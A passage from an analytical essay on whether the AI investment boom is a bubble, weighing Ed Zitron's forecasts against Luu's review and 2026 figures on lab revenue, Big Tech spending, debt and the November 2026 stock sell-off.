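Zitron's strongest language was about OpenAI and Google. He said of one OpenAI forecast that he was surprised it wasn't "some kind of financial crime to say it out loud". Luu finds that OpenAI has met that forecast so far. It could still miss the targets for later years.

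Google aimed for 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025. Zitron called the target so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini had about 350 million users that spring, according to court figures reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users*. Willison notes that it had 450 million in July and more than 650 million by October. Luu puts the year-end figure at 750 million, 50% above the target. Google announced 900 million in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than a billion monthly users that October.

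These figures show that Zitron's forecast was wrong, but they are weak evidence about revenue. A monthly user may pay nothing and open the app only occasionally, and Google can promote Gemini through its other products. Luu points out that this ability to promote Gemini undermines Zitron's own position, because if Google was desperate enough to put AI everywhere, as Zitron also claimed, it could easily have reached 500 million users.

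Some of Zitron's longer-range doubts can't be settled yet. In June 2026 he argued that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing it had ordered. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow roughly 37% a year to reach about 2.6 times that level in three years. That looks possible for a company whose revenue rose 47% in a single quarter, though that was down from 144% the quarter before. Zitron also claims that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030, which would be much harder to reach.

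### What customers get for their money

Zitron has even said that demand for AI doesn't exist. Anthropic's $33 billion of sales in nine months shows that it does, but customers can later decide that what they bought wasn't worth the price. In October 2026, two days after the prospectus appeared, Zitron (2026) still called generative AI's impact on the world economy "dubious" in *Exit Liquidity*.

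*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, gives this view some support. It found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though the labs' sales were growing very fast. But the survey counts companies rather than dollars, so a few heavy users, such as software firms, could be earning good returns while most companies gain nothing they can measure. Some benefits may also take time to reach profits, or go to employees who finish their work sooner.

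If customers are disappointed, the labs could lose revenue quickly. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and warns that this exposes the company to falling prices. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could reduce their spending or stop. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, and it may not want to keep that business.

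Total sales can't show how many customers are disappointed, because new customers may be replacing those who leave. A better test would be to track the companies that began paying in a given year and measure how much they spend the next year, excluding start-ups that pay with investors' money. If most of them spend at least as much, they probably find the software worth its price.

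## Whether the AI boom is a bubble, and whether it has burst

Real sales don't rule out a bubble, because investors can overpay for a business that has paying customers. By late November 2026, Nvidia, Oracle and the data center company CoreWeave had lost between a third and a half of their stock market value since January. The wider market fell much less and then recovered about half of its loss. In July 2024, Conover expected the bubble to burst soon. It didn't burst in the next two years, and the argument that it would relied on a mistaken forecast that models would stop improving. Zitron's present case, which relies on debt and long contracts, is stronger.

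### What makes a boom a bubble

An asset's price can exceed what its income supports. Suppose a share will pay $5 a year indefinitely. An investor who wants a 5% return can pay $100 for it. At $300, the same income gives a return of less than 2%, so the purchase makes sense only if somebody later pays even more. Once buyers stop expecting that, the price can drop back toward $100 even though nothing about the company has changed.

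Nobody knows an asset's future income, so a bubble is hard to prove while it lasts. Martin (2026) writes in *تراجع حمى الذكاء الاصطناعي في الأسواق*, an Arabic translation of a Financial Times column, that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, Anthropic needs a profit of $60 billion a year to justify that value, which is nearly as much as its current revenue. The price is reasonable if its sales multiply and a good share becomes profit.

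The dot-com crash showed that a bubble can form around a very useful technology, and that people who are right about the technology can still lose most of what they invested. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 78%. Pets.com closed within a year of selling shares to the public. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company later became one of the largest in the world. Cisco, which made the equipment that connected the internet, survived, but its shares took until December 2025 to regain their peak.

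Overbuilding is a different mistake, in which companies build more than customers will pay to use. In the 1990s telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone then needed. Several went bankrupt, but other companies later used the cable. AI chips may be less useful to later companies, because they go out of date in a few years. An investment boom can also end because construction is finished. Martin reports that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, is optimistic about AI's economic return but sees a risk that investment will stop growing, and perhaps fall, once the data centers are complete. Hatzius doesn't expect this in 2027.

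A single company, such as OpenAI, can also fail in a soundly priced industry if it borrows too much or loses its customers to a rival.

### The argument of July 2024

No written account of the July 2024 episode sets out its case for a burst in steps, but the points that Conover and Zitron made there fit together as follows:

1. Models will soon stop improving, because companies are running out of human text to train them on.
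2. Unless the models improve, AI can't earn enough to repay what companies spend on it.
3. The spending can continue only while investors believe that it will pay off.
4. Investors will therefore soon lose that belief, and the boom will end.

Conover's forecast that the bubble will soon burst depends almost entirely on the training data. If models keep improving, investors have a reason to continue paying for years, even while income lags.

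### Why the models kept improving

The Factually! description cites a study of training data, probably *Will we run out of data?* by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, who published a revised version in June 2024. They estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public human text, and that if trends continued, labs would be training models on that much text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

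They suggested that labs could then keep making progress by using text written by models, data from other fields, and methods that learn more from the same material.

Labs found much of their new training material in problems whose answers a computer can check. A model tries a programming task many times, and a program runs each attempt against a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to a pass. This requires problems and tests, but no new human-written essays. OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length in this way, in September 2024, two months after the episode.

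Labs also got better results from trained models by letting them work longer and correct their own mistakes. Luu had pointed out in 2024 that a model could write halfway decent code if a program kept rerunning the model until the code passed its tests.

Zitron reached the same wrong conclusion as Conover through a different argument. In a 2024 passage quoted by simianwords, he wrote that he saw "no signs" that the design behind these models could do significantly more. According to Luu, Zitron also argued at the time that models already made things up as rarely as they ever would. In January 2026 he was still saying that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", although Luu notes that Zitron had conceded some limited improvement by the middle of the year.

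The models have improved enormously. In September 2026, a team of Anthropic's AI agents, working under one researcher, took 11 days to complete the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

However, a proof earns a lab little money directly, and better answers can cost more to produce. A model that reasons for ten minutes uses far more computing power than one that replies immediately. The methods that kept investors interested also raised the costs that Zitron complains about.

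### Whether AI can repay the spending

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their businesses bring in.

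Microsoft's figures show how much income such spending needs. Zitron (2026) says in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that in the year to June 2026, Microsoft had about $34 billion of AI revenue and about $115 billion of capital expenditure, most of it for AI. If the equipment lasts six years, one year's purchases spread over that time cost about $19 billion a year, which the $34 billion easily covers. But if Microsoft buys the same amount every year, the yearly cost reaches $115 billion by the sixth year. Its AI revenue would have to more than triple to match that, with nothing left for electricity and staff.

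This is a rough test, since buildings last longer than chips and some of the spending has other uses. It also leaves out any help that AI gives to Microsoft's other products. Still, capital expenditure has since risen to a little over $45 billion a quarter, so the target is rising. Revenue is also growing, partly because OpenAI is paying more. But OpenAI, which loses money, provided 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June.

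The technology companies used to pay for most of this spending out of profits, but they now increasingly borrow by selling bonds (Associated Press, *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, 2026). Zitron argues in *Credit Crunch* (2026) that the cost of borrowing could end the boom. Lenders can lend to the US government instead, at what they regard as almost no risk, so a data center company has to offer them a higher interest rate. When he wrote in October, ten-year government bonds yielded about 5.3%. He expects the labs to need at least $50 billion of new debt every year, probably with low credit ratings.

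He also reported that $18 billion of debt for Oracle data centers was trading at 84 cents on the dollar. A bond that pays $6 a year on $100 yields 6% at full price, but just over 7% at $84. Anyone borrowing for a similar project then has to offer at least that yield. The pressure from government bonds had eased slightly by 4 December, when the ten-year yield was 5.02%, though investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate the following week.

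The first step of the July 2024 argument was wrong, because the models did improve. But AI income may still fall short of the spending, which was the second step.

### The sell-off of November 2026

AI stocks drove the American market to a record in October 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, was worth almost $5.7 trillion at its peak. On 20 November the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 3.7%, and the Nasdaq Composite lost its remaining gains for the year (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). That left the S&P 500 more than 10% below its record (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026).

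Some companies fell much further. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) puts the year's losses at 32.7% for Nvidia, 44.8% for CoreWeave and 48.1% for Oracle. Baker, an economist, has long argued that the boom is a bubble and wants it to burst early, because a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts.

Doubts about AI profits were only one cause of the fall. Investors also worried about interest rates and about newly elected Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suddenly resigned. He returned on 23 November, and the S&P 500 gained 5.6% that week, its best since April 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026).

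Then, on 4 December, the S&P 500 dropped 1.5% and Nvidia 7.8%. Huang had faced senators the day before over the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. Investors had also learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That was almost twice its pace in the second quarter, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) adds that it had barely changed in two months.

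The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297, roughly 5% below its record. It had partly recovered from what Wall Street calls a correction (a fall of 10%) rather than a bear market (a fall of at least 20%). It was also about 32% higher than on the day in July 2024 when Conover and Zitron's episode came out, so anyone who sold a broad index fund because of the episode missed that gain.

Nvidia, the chipmaker at the center of the boom, looks different. Baker puts its loss in market value since October at more than $2.5 trillion, which would leave it worth at most about $3.2 trillion on 20 November. That is close to its value when the episode came out, so it had lost more than two years of gains. A bubble in some AI stocks may therefore have started to burst, but prices could still recover. A good week doesn't settle the matter, because the dot-com crash lasted two and a half years and included several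 strong rallies.

Investors haven't lost as much faith in the labs. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the middle of the sell-off. They reached $115 on the first day and had fallen to $91.88 by 27 November, then rose almost 16% the next trading day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

Early backers have done far better. Fortune reported in November that the investment firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, about 16 times as much. Until the firm sells, this paper gain depends on what other investors will pay, and large owners can't all sell at once without driving down the price. Investors' confidence can also change quickly. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo on 4 December but ended the day down 7%, partly because of the report on OpenAI's revenue,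 according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

Chip exports are another way a fall could spread. Martin says that American technology companies pay chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, and that much of this money returns to the United States as investment in shares. Higher share prices help pay for more data centers. If chip orders dropped, less money would flow into American shares.

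### Luu's review of Zitron's forecasts

Zitron's record gives some reason to doubt his forecasts of a collapse. Luu reviewed it in 2026 and concluded that the forecasts that had come due were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them. His most detailed example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the three companies' revenue, shown here with year-over-year growth.

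| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion (+22%) | $201 billion (+22%) | $117 billion (+30%) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion (+14%) | $403 billion (+15%) | $230 billion (+23%) |
| Microsoft | $262 billion (+15%) | $305 billion (+17%) | $173 billion (+18%) |

Operating profit also rose at all three companies in each of these periods. That is hard to reconcile with Zitron's claim that they pushed AI into their products out of desperation. It is weaker evidence against his idea of the rot economy, because a company can make more money by making its product worse. Luu, who once worked at Google, says the company gradually made advertisements look more like search results, which confused users and raised revenue.

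Rising profit also doesn't mean that the AI spending has paid off. Accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life, so most of the money spent in 2026 will reduce profits in later years. The effect may already be visible at Meta, where operating profit grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, a third as fast as revenue.

Luu also criticizes Zitron for writing that the coding start-up Cursor had no realistic buyer, since it later sold for $60 billion. Zitron was wrong about the buyer, but the sale can't show that Cursor was worth the price, because high prices are expected in a bubble.

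Luu's review also has limits. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and removed predictions he considered untestable or pointless. He scored the rest alone and thinks it "almost certain" that he made several errors. He has corrected one, after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about an earlier model, GPT-4.5.

Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise much more money. Other critics have counted this forecast against him, but Luu doesn't call it false, because OpenAI raised the money. Luu left it out of the scoring because a company that spends more than it earns nearly always has to either collapse or raise more money.

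### What Zitron forecasts now

Zitron has largely stopped giving dates for when the bubble will pop. In a passage Luu quotes, he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he preferred to describe the conditions under which it would pop. Luu objects that many of Zitron's later statements can't be proved wrong. A condition can still be tested if it is a specific event, and in his latest newsletter Zitron comes close to naming OpenAI or Anthropic failing to pay for the computing they have ordered as that event.

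*The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on 1 December 2026, describes about $4.6 trillion of "time-bombs" at nine companies. The largest part is over $3 trillion of commitments that the Federal Reserve found outside the balance sheets of large technology companies. About $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't begun. Most of the rest is for contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service, and for promises to cover losses on leased property. The total also includes $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend and $718 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect to receive from OpenAI.

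That total counts some of the same computing twice. Suppose OpenAI owes Oracle $100 for the use of a data center, and Oracle owes the building's owner $80. The two debts add up to $180, but if OpenAI pays its $100, Oracle can use $80 of it to pay the owner. The total therefore overstates how much money AI's customers and investors must provide. It does show how a missed payment would spread, because Oracle would still owe the $80 if OpenAI paid nothing.

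Zitron admits he doesn't know how large the damage would be or when it might come. Many of the payment schedules are secret, and he says companies have disclosed little about which contracts they can cancel. His evidence is strongest on how much the large cloud companies depend on two customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for over $1 trillion of the future revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract.

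The two labs are in very different positions, though. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit*, Sebastian Mallaby and Rebecca Patterson discuss whether the danger is an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad AI bubble. According to the episode's notes, it is, and it's unclear whether investors will keep financing OpenAI until its revenue catches up. Figures since then fit this view fairly well. Anthropic has roughly covered its costs in 2026, while OpenAI's sales have stalled below target.

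An OpenAI failure could still hurt companies that are otherwise sound. Oracle would suffer most because, as Baker notes, it has no other hugely profitable business to support its data centers, and its bonds already yield as much as junk debt. Microsoft is better protected, since OpenAI provided only about 7% of its revenue in the year to June. Some of the data centers OpenAI abandoned would find new tenants, perhaps including Anthropic, which ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter. But Anthropic might pay much less if a lot of capacity came onto the market at once, and lenders who had counted on OpenAI's rent would lose money.

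OpenAI may list its shares in 2027. Its prospectus would have to describe its main obligations and could show how much of the $718 billion it must pay even if its sales don't recover.
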